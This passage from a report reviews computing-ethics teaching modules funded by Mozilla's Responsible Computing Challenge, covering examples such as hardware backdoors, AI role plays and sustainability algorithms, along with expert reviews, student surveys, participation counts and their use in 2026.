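Harvard's module on hardware backdoors goes further into moral philosophy. A hardware backdoor gives access to a device from below its operating system. *Hardware Backdoors and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Gabor, 2023) describes a 2021 class for an upper-level course on computer hardware, in which students compare two cases. Intel AMT lets a company's IT department control its computers remotely, including some that are switched off, but criminals have exploited it. The Clipper Chip, a wiretapping device that the US National Security Agency designed in the 1990s, never came into wide use.

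Before class, students read ten pages on the doctrine of double effect, a principle for judging actions with both good and bad results. It permits such an action if the action itself is good or neutral, the harm is a side effect rather than the means of achieving the benefit, and the benefit is large enough to justify the harm. To separate means from side effects, students ask the person acting "How do you mean to do that?" to identify the means and "Why?" to identify the goal.

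In groups, students list the benefits and harms of each technology, sort the harms and decide whether someone should build it. Repairing a computer remotely with Intel AMT doesn't depend on criminals getting in, so the security risk looks like a side effect, and the argument is mainly about how large that risk is. The Clipper Chip is harder to defend because it was supposed to work by giving access to private conversations.

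The only graded work is a final exam question about a variant of the trolley problem. In the original problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the exam version, the two tracks join in a loop, so the diverted trolley would still hit the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. That person's death now seems to be the means of saving the others, so the doctrine arguably forbids diverting the trolley, which it allowed in the original. Students have to explain whether it does, which tests whether they can apply the doctrine and see its limits.

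Students in the 2021 class decided that nobody should build Intel AMT, although it is widely used and causes little controversy. Gabor suspects that they expected an ethical analysis to favour the most restrictive answer, and suggests warning future classes against that assumption. The version in Mozilla's *Hardware Backdoors and Responsibility* has different goals, which centre on rights and when there is strong enough reason to override them, so teachers should check which version they have.

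### Harms of AI

Two of the modules on AI are role plays about a city's decision. In Miami Dade College's exercise, students act out a city hall discussion about whether the local police should adopt facial recognition. The college's *Role Play Scenario* gives the teacher an objective, an activity design, a scenario and a set of roles. Participants have played the mayor, the owner of the company selling the technology, a software developer and a resident affected by it. According to Mozilla's *Ethical Implications of the Adoption of Facial Recognition Technology*, students should consider the values behind each person's position and then agree on a recommendation. The college held one session as a public event in November 2019 (*Ethical Considerations and Social Responsibility of Facial Recognition adoption*, 2019).

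In Georgia Tech's exercise, *Role Play Scenario* (Borenstein, Meng and colleagues, 2019), students sit on a committee of stakeholders that must advise whether to let a company test self-driving buses in a city centre for a year. Mozilla's *Role Play* recommends at least two hours, but the exercise can fit into a single class if students receive their roles beforehand. It works in courses of different types and sizes. The team made a similar exercise on using AI to assess university applicants. The exercises come with documents and talking points, and there are materials for training teaching assistants to run them.

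Neither role play involves programming, and each group mainly produces a recommendation rather than an essay. A teacher who needs to grade students individually could ask each one to write a page afterwards on what would have changed their character's mind.

Allegheny College's "Health and Artificial Intelligence" is about fitness trackers and health apps, which one in five American adults uses daily, according to Mozilla. It raises the question of how companies collect and use the data from them. Allegheny originally planned to combine readings and practical work with expert talks, in courses on subjects such as AI and data analytics. Mozilla's short description doesn't specify a task or anything for students to hand in, so teachers will need to look at the module itself before deciding where to use it.

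Colorado's Black Mirror Writers Room takes its name from a British television series about technology going wrong. Students choose an existing technology, imagine how it might develop, and work in groups on the plot of a possible episode, which they then share with the class. The activity is easy to run because it needs no special materials. The harder part for the teacher is bringing the discussion back to what somebody could do now to prevent the disaster they imagined. Mozilla reports that the Colorado team revised the exercise and studied its effects through interviews.

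### History, society and the environment

Teachers can use the ideas in Berkeley's Human Contexts and Ethics Toolkit in many lessons. Mozilla says the toolkit is meant to help students find where power and value choices enter technical work. A class might use it to ask who decided what a dataset would record, and who had no say. Teachers have to build the assignments themselves, as Berkeley did with its homework on Trump's tweets.

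At Buffalo, students spent two weeks on the Impossible Project, which ended with a public event. Mozilla describes the project as an exercise in imagining how the world would have to change before computing could be anti-racist. The framework comes from Dalia Muller, a historian at the university. Two weeks is a lot of time in a technical course, and the project depends on a teacher who can lead an open-ended discussion about race, so it would be harder to adopt elsewhere than a programming assignment.

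The sustainability lessons that Mozilla lists under Brown fit much more easily into an ordinary course. In one assignment from *Responsible Problem Solving*, meant for late in a data structures course, students find duplicate entries in voting rolls. They learn how the amount of work grows with the size of the list and how this affects energy use. Comparing every pair in a list of a million voters takes about 500 billion comparisons. A hash table, which stores each record in a place calculated from its contents, needs roughly one look-up per voter. Students hand in a program, and the assignment is large enough to be a final project.

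A second lesson, for an algorithms course, uses a Python package that estimates the electricity use and carbon emissions of a piece of code. It includes slides and homework. An environmental studies specialist at Haverford College helped create both lessons. They are among the best matches between a technical and a social subject in the collection, because the better algorithm also uses less energy.

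Computing Ethics Narratives starts from stories. By late 2022 it had 14 modules, which computer science teachers had used with 464 students in nine courses, according to Mozilla. In one activity, small groups read stories about facial recognition and then consider what would happen if Colby College used the technology to manage campus life. They list benefits and harms for students, staff, alumni and parents, discuss whether the stories changed their minds, and make recommendations. A teacher elsewhere could substitute the name of their own college.

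### Adding reflection to an existing assignment

Teachers can keep their current assignments and add a template from Bemidji State University's *Adding Responsible CS to a Programming Assignment* (2022). The template uses four steps (consider, analyse, review and evaluate) from *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021), a guide by the Committee on Professional Ethics of the ACM, the main American society for computer scientists.

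Suppose that students have to write a program to keep track of library loans. They could use the four steps like this:

- **Consider** who might be affected. Borrowers may not want anyone to know what they read, while librarians need to recover missing books.
- **Analyse** the details. The program has to link a book to a borrower during the loan, but it could delete the link when the book comes back.
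- **Review** other obligations and limits. The library may have a privacy policy, or may need to keep records of unpaid fines.
- **Evaluate** the options. Deleting old loans protects borrowers but prevents the library from recommending books based on them. Students choose a design, explain the trade-off and suggest how to check later whether they chose well.

Students hand in their written reflection with their code. Bemidji State University provides one rubric for students new to this kind of reflection and another for those who have done it in several courses. The template works best when the program has recognisable users. Reviewers in the university's *RCS in Programming Assignments* (2022) note that teachers must supply much of the guidance themselves, including an introduction to ethical reasoning.

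### What later grantees have published

Since 2023, the easiest published work to find has been by students rather than teachers. Mozilla's wiki lists many projects from Kenya. At Dedan Kimathi University of Technology, where the grant supported a second-year programming course, students built online voting systems and a quiz on cybersecurity. Students at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology designed robots, including a companion for children that responds to their emotions. A team at the University of Embu made a program that predicts disease in maize, with a reported accuracy of 99%.

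WebEase, from Marian College Kuttikkanam in Kerala, is the only Indian project on the list. It is an open-source tool that adds a screen reader and AI summaries to websites, and sites have loaded it more than 1.1 million times since it launched in 2025.

Kirinyaga University's short animation about a skincare program that fails to diagnose darker skin could open a class discussion of biased data. Other entries make broad claims about privacy or reducing bias, and students could check these claims against the code where it is public.

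Mozilla also lists American student projects from Arizona State, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Western Governors University. Several are about letting people move an AI system's memory of them from one service to another. Only Harvard appears among the Challenge's grantees, so the other universities' projects do not show what the grants produced. For South Africa, the wiki lists 1,247 students and 40 staff, but no projects or teaching materials. The 2026 American grantees have only just started.

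Several of the newer grantees planned reusable lessons. Mozilla describes modules on responsible language processing at Digital University Kerala, and case studies on fairness and transparency at the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Kottayam. The University of Nairobi's computing and philosophy departments planned to teach social effects together in two courses, including data structures and algorithms. In the United States, Mozilla funded AI ethics modules for six courses at Winston-Salem State University and work on "responsible datasets in context" at the University of Washington. Mozilla's descriptions of these projects cover only plans and don't link to finished lessons. The wiki names each project's leader, so teachers can ask that person for the materials.

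## How good the materials are and what students learn from them

### Expert reviews

Bemidji State University used Challenge money to have eight experts review more than 40 modules, so teachers could see what each one would require of them. The panel included Colleen Greer, a sociologist, and Marty Wolf, a computer scientist, who led the university's project.

Bemidji State University's *Module Evaluation Criteria* (2022) lists the questions reviewers asked about each module. They classified modules by the courses they would suit and by their topic in the 2013 edition of the main curriculum guidelines for computer science. They considered what background a teacher would need and what the teacher would have to put together alone. They also asked what preparation students would need, whether only some groups would find the examples familiar, how much class time the module takes, and whether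 it has a clear rubric. The last questions are about focus, such as whose voices are central and whether the module steers students away from "solutionism", the belief that every social problem has a technical fix. The criteria don't include evidence that students learned anything.

Some modules come from outside the Challenge. "Developers as Prioritizers", a programming exercise for a first course, appears to belong to a collection by panel member Evan Peck of Bucknell University, which Mozilla did not fund until 2023. Students play the Moral Machine, an MIT web game about whom a self-driving car should kill, then write a program that reproduces their own priorities. Bemidji State University's *Developers as Prioritizers* (2022) reviews the exercise and finds it fairly straightforward and short enough for one lab session, but the teacher has to write the learning outcomes and decide how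 to grade the work. The game also encourages students to rank people by traits such as physical fitness, so the panel suggests discussing the assignment with a philosopher and a social scientist.

Another outside module, from MIT, introduces middle school pupils to bias in AI. According to Bemidji State University's *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it has slides, learning goals and detailed activities, and a teacher with no background could use it immediately. College students would need harder reading and different examples. The module trains its software on pictures of cats and dogs, which does little to show how such systems treat people.

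Panel members also reviewed their own project's work. Wolf helped lead the review of Bemidji State's module on the philosophy of technology. Bemidji State University's *Ethical Design and the Philosophy of Technology* (2022) praises the module as ready to drop into a course and its teacher's guide as thorough. But it also finds the guide dense and criticizes the module for relying on a single white male philosopher, which the reviewers thought could reinforce Silicon Valley's myth of the visionary genius. Two other panel members led the review of the university's template for programming assignments. Bemidji State University reports that the template has a clear rubric, but that teachers need to revise it so that students can tell what they are supposed to learn. The criticisms in both reviews are specific enough to be useful, although the panel was still judging its colleagues.

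Of these four modules, only the template has a tool for grading students' work. The reviewers noted that many ethics modules give students an experience but no work for the teacher to mark. That also makes it hard to find out what students have learned.

### Northeastern's survey

The most detailed figures come from Northeastern University, where two philosophers taught short modules in five computing courses in autumn 2021. The modules covered "values analysis", or working out whom a design affects and where their interests conflict. Most students had two 100-minute sessions. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules (*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, 2022). Of the 431 students, 189 gave usable responses to both surveys, which asked them to rate statements from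 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in brief | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to work with experts from other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 |
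| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The researchers wanted agreement to fall on the statement about the law and rise on the other three about design. The last statement was a check because it concerns the past, so its average should not have changed. It rose by 0.08, as much as the average for considering moral implications. Once the researchers allowed for this drift, only the changes on values and the law were statistically significant.

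Many students had little room to improve, since 64% had already given the strongest answer on moral implications before the module. The survey also had only one question for each attitude. It had no comparison group, so other parts of the course could have contributed to the changes. The clearest result is that students became more likely to agree that values enter design at many points, an idea the modules had just taught them.

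Students' own assessments were more positive. They gave average ratings between 3.88 and 4.23 to statements that the module had helped them notice ethical issues, appreciate their range, want to address them at work and know where to find help. To test whether students were just being polite, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming. The average rating was only 2.58, which suggests they were not agreeing with everything. But they could still have overestimated how much they learned about ethics.

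### Smaller studies of students and teachers

At the University of Colorado, Boulder, Jarzemsky and colleagues showed their assignment about Catter, the social network for cats, to 16 students in five focus groups. They left the word "ethics" out of the invitations to avoid attracting only students who already cared about it. The students discussed the assignment without having to complete it for a course, and all but two thought its video and reflection questions belonged in a computing class. They quickly connected the cats' filter with censorship and echo chambers. One student began to question the ready-made functions she had used in other courses, asking "how much do you just put your blind trust in it?"

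Some students said they would rather study ethics separately, and some saw the written part as an easy way to raise a grade. A few worried that such assignments might push a particular set of values. Students in the groups also talked a lot about filters removing harmless posts but rarely about filters missing harmful ones, and many concluded that no moderation would be better. To fix this weakness in the story, the team proposed having the dogs spread false information about a vet clinic, so that students would see a reason to moderate. It also rewrote the instructions as steps, added help with the sentiment analysis software and dropped a confusing question. The groups had sixteen volunteers, which was enough to find these problems but too few to show what a class would learn.

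The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) followed first-year students for longer. All of them studied topics such as bias and privacy, and one group also had student-led discussions throughout the course. *Responsible Computing* (McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues, 2022) draws on project work and interviews from the course, and on further interviews eight months later. Students recognised that technology poses particular risks to people because of their race, gender and, to some extent, age, but they struggled to say who was responsible or what a designer should do about it. The researchers valued peer-led discussion but thought other group discussions were meaningful too, so a teacher need not adopt the peer-led format to benefit.

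Eight months later, the UMBC students tended to remember and apply the ideas closest to their own identity. A teacher who wants students to think about other people's problems may therefore need examples that affect several groups.

Klassen and Fiesler report something similar in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, a study of the Black Mirror Writers Room, which dozens of instructors have used in ethics and technical courses. One of the 12 instructors they interviewed said that people draw heavily on their own experience when they imagine harms, unless someone prompts them carefully. Shapiro, Lovegall and colleagues published a 2021 conference paper on using the Georgia Tech role plays across a curriculum. Doore and colleagues cite it as an example of engaging students through stories and drama, but give no results on learning.

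### Skill and later conduct

A student may agree that design involves values and still miss a problem in an unfamiliar system. Kopec and colleagues considered using existing tests of moral reasoning, but some took a lot of work to mark and all had slightly different purposes. UMBC's project work comes closest to direct evidence of what students can do.

None of these studies followed students into jobs, where deadlines or managers may influence them more than a class they took years earlier. Kopec and colleagues say that judging the effect on society would require tracking students after they start work.

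Evidence of what students learn is weak throughout the field. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers published up to 2022 and found that 69% evaluated the teaching. Most of these relied on students' own reports, course evaluations or the instructor's reflections. A department could get better evidence with fairly little effort by giving students a new case before and after a module and having someone grade the shuffled answers without knowing which came first.

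### How many students took part

Mozilla's 2022 review says that the first cohort created over 100 classes for more than 15,000 students. It also says that Berkeley alone reached 20,000, so the overall figure is clearly too low. The programme's wiki page, Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Mozilla Education*, had higher numbers in November 2026. The last column of this table is the page's student figures divided by its staff figures.

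| Cohort | Students | Faculty and staff | Students per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first | 26,385 | 460 | 57 |
| United States, second | 31,889 | 128 | 249 |
| Kenya | 2,847 | 50 | 57 |
| India | 1,843 | 204 | 9 |
| South Africa | 1,247 | 40 | 31 |
| Total | 64,211 | 882 | 73 |

Berkeley accounts for about three-quarters of the first American cohort if that cohort's figure includes the university's 20,000 students. Most of the other counts in the 2022 review are far smaller, such as about 700 students at Allegheny College, 600 at Santa Clara University and nearly 400 at Georgetown. The figures in the last column may vary because class sizes differ or because grantees counted differently.

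The wiki doesn't define what counts as reaching a student, so someone who took several courses might be counted more than once. At Northeastern, the courses in the 2021 study had 462 enrolments but 431 different students. The totals also count a student who answered one homework question the same as one who spent a semester on the subject. They are reasonable evidence that the grants got material into many courses, some of them very large, but not that the material worked.

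Reuse elsewhere is harder to count, because a teacher can download an assignment without telling anyone. Mozilla reports that the University of Toronto, Stanford, Tufts and the Technion in Israel have adopted or studied Harvard's model. The Computing Ethics Narratives team developed a course for Pan-Atlantic University in Nigeria. Northeastern made two permanent appointments to keep its modules going and found money to extend them to its campuses in Britain and California. Most of these examples involve people spreading a programme, which takes more effort than posting files online.

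### Why teachers leave ethics out

The best evidence that online materials help comes from *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023), a survey partly funded by the Challenge. It covered 138 people who taught computing in higher education, over 90% of them in the United States. Among those who already included ethics in a course, 55% named online resources as the most useful help, and about a third named working with colleagues. The invitation mentioned ethics, so teachers with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to answer.

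Lack of time is a common obstacle. About 68% agreed that including ethics takes a substantial commitment from the teacher, and some said they would have to drop a technical topic. Assignments that replace an ordinary exercise, such as Colorado's, partly solve this problem because students practise the same programming skill. But the teacher still has to prepare for the discussion and find time to hold it.

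Lack of expertise was less of a problem than the Challenge's founders might have expected. Two-thirds of the teachers felt confident about including ethics, and 15% did not. But one worried that colleagues would teach it badly, and even confident teachers might. Teachers can use Bemidji State's reviews to see when they need to do more reading or find a partner. Smith and colleagues argue that a machine learning teacher doesn't need to read Kant, but should be able to learn the ethics of machine learning well enough to teach it.

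About half of the teachers thought that some computing topics have no ethical side. Several left ethics out of courses on algorithms or discrete mathematics for this reason. The assignments from Haverford, Utah and Brown are good counterexamples for algorithms, since students can see the connection to ethics in the problem itself. There is less material for advanced and specialised courses, and some teachers had to write their own.

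Shared materials do least to make up for a lack of institutional support. Some teachers had no control over the syllabus, and 41% of those surveyed were not on the tenure track, so many had little job security. Teachers who had a professional community where they could discuss ethics were more likely to include it in their courses. The community may have encouraged them, but people who already teach ethics may also be more likely to seek one out. Mozilla's events can provide such contacts, and the Playbook has arguments to use with colleagues, but universities still have to give their staff the time.

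### Current curriculum guidance

Doore and colleagues wrote their 2025 guide as part of Computer Science Curricula 2023, which replaced the 2013 guidelines that Bemidji State's panel used. The guide draws heavily on the Challenge. It refers teachers to the Playbook on subjects from difficult conversations to managing assistants, and 21 of its 23 example assignments, modules and courses come from institutions that the Challenge has funded or from their partners. This endorsement is not independent, because Doore and Rudra both worked on funded projects and another author, Joycelyn Streator, lists the Mozilla Foundation as an affiliation.

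The guide advises teachers who are new to the subject or short of time to begin with a single assignment in which students solve a normal technical problem whose story has a social dimension. With more time, a teacher can add a module, preferably one that covers a topic already in the course. A separate module is easier to arrange when a visiting expert leads it. The most ambitious change to an existing course is to run one theme, such as access to fast internet, through several lectures and assignments.

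Doore and colleagues recommend that departments combine these changes with a dedicated ethics course. They cite a survey of 500 American computer science degrees, about half of which already required a course on technology and ethics.

The grading advice is probably the most useful to anyone adopting the early modules. In Doore and colleagues' experience, students who hand in only code concentrate on the code and ignore the ethics. They recommend adding short written answers in which students explain the social implications of their design choices. This would mean changing Colorado's original admissions assignment, which left the ethical part ungraded.

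### Using the modules in 2026

Most of the modules from the first cohort, and the evidence about them, predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Northeastern surveyed its students in autumn 2021, and Bemidji State's panel reviewed "Developers as Prioritizers" that December. Students who use generative AI for much of their coursework may learn less from the same assignments, especially those done at home.

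Catter's keyword lists and older sentiment analysis software still show how a simple filter fails, but a chatbot can now write both the filter and the reflection. The written answers that Doore and colleagues recommend adding therefore no longer ensure that students have thought about the problem. One focus group student suggested having pairs try to break each other's filters and then fix them, which is a better task now. A teacher could let students generate the first version with AI and grade them on the failures they find and how they explain those failures in class.

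Activities that depend on discussion have aged better. A student may use a chatbot to prepare for the facial recognition role play, but still has to answer the mayor or an angry resident in person. The Black Mirror Writers Room stays current because students choose the technology. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) have since used it outside the classroom, in design workshops where community members imagined both harmful and liberating technologies. The cake-cutting and hash table lessons have also aged well because the mathematics hasn't changed.

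The early modules are much less useful for teaching about AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most programming assignments assume that students write the code themselves and can explain each decision in it. Students who use an agent may have to answer for decisions they never saw, and the UMBC students already found it hard to say who was responsible for a system's harms. A teacher could adapt Bemidji State's template by asking students which actions an agent should need permission for and how anyone would notice if it made a mistake.
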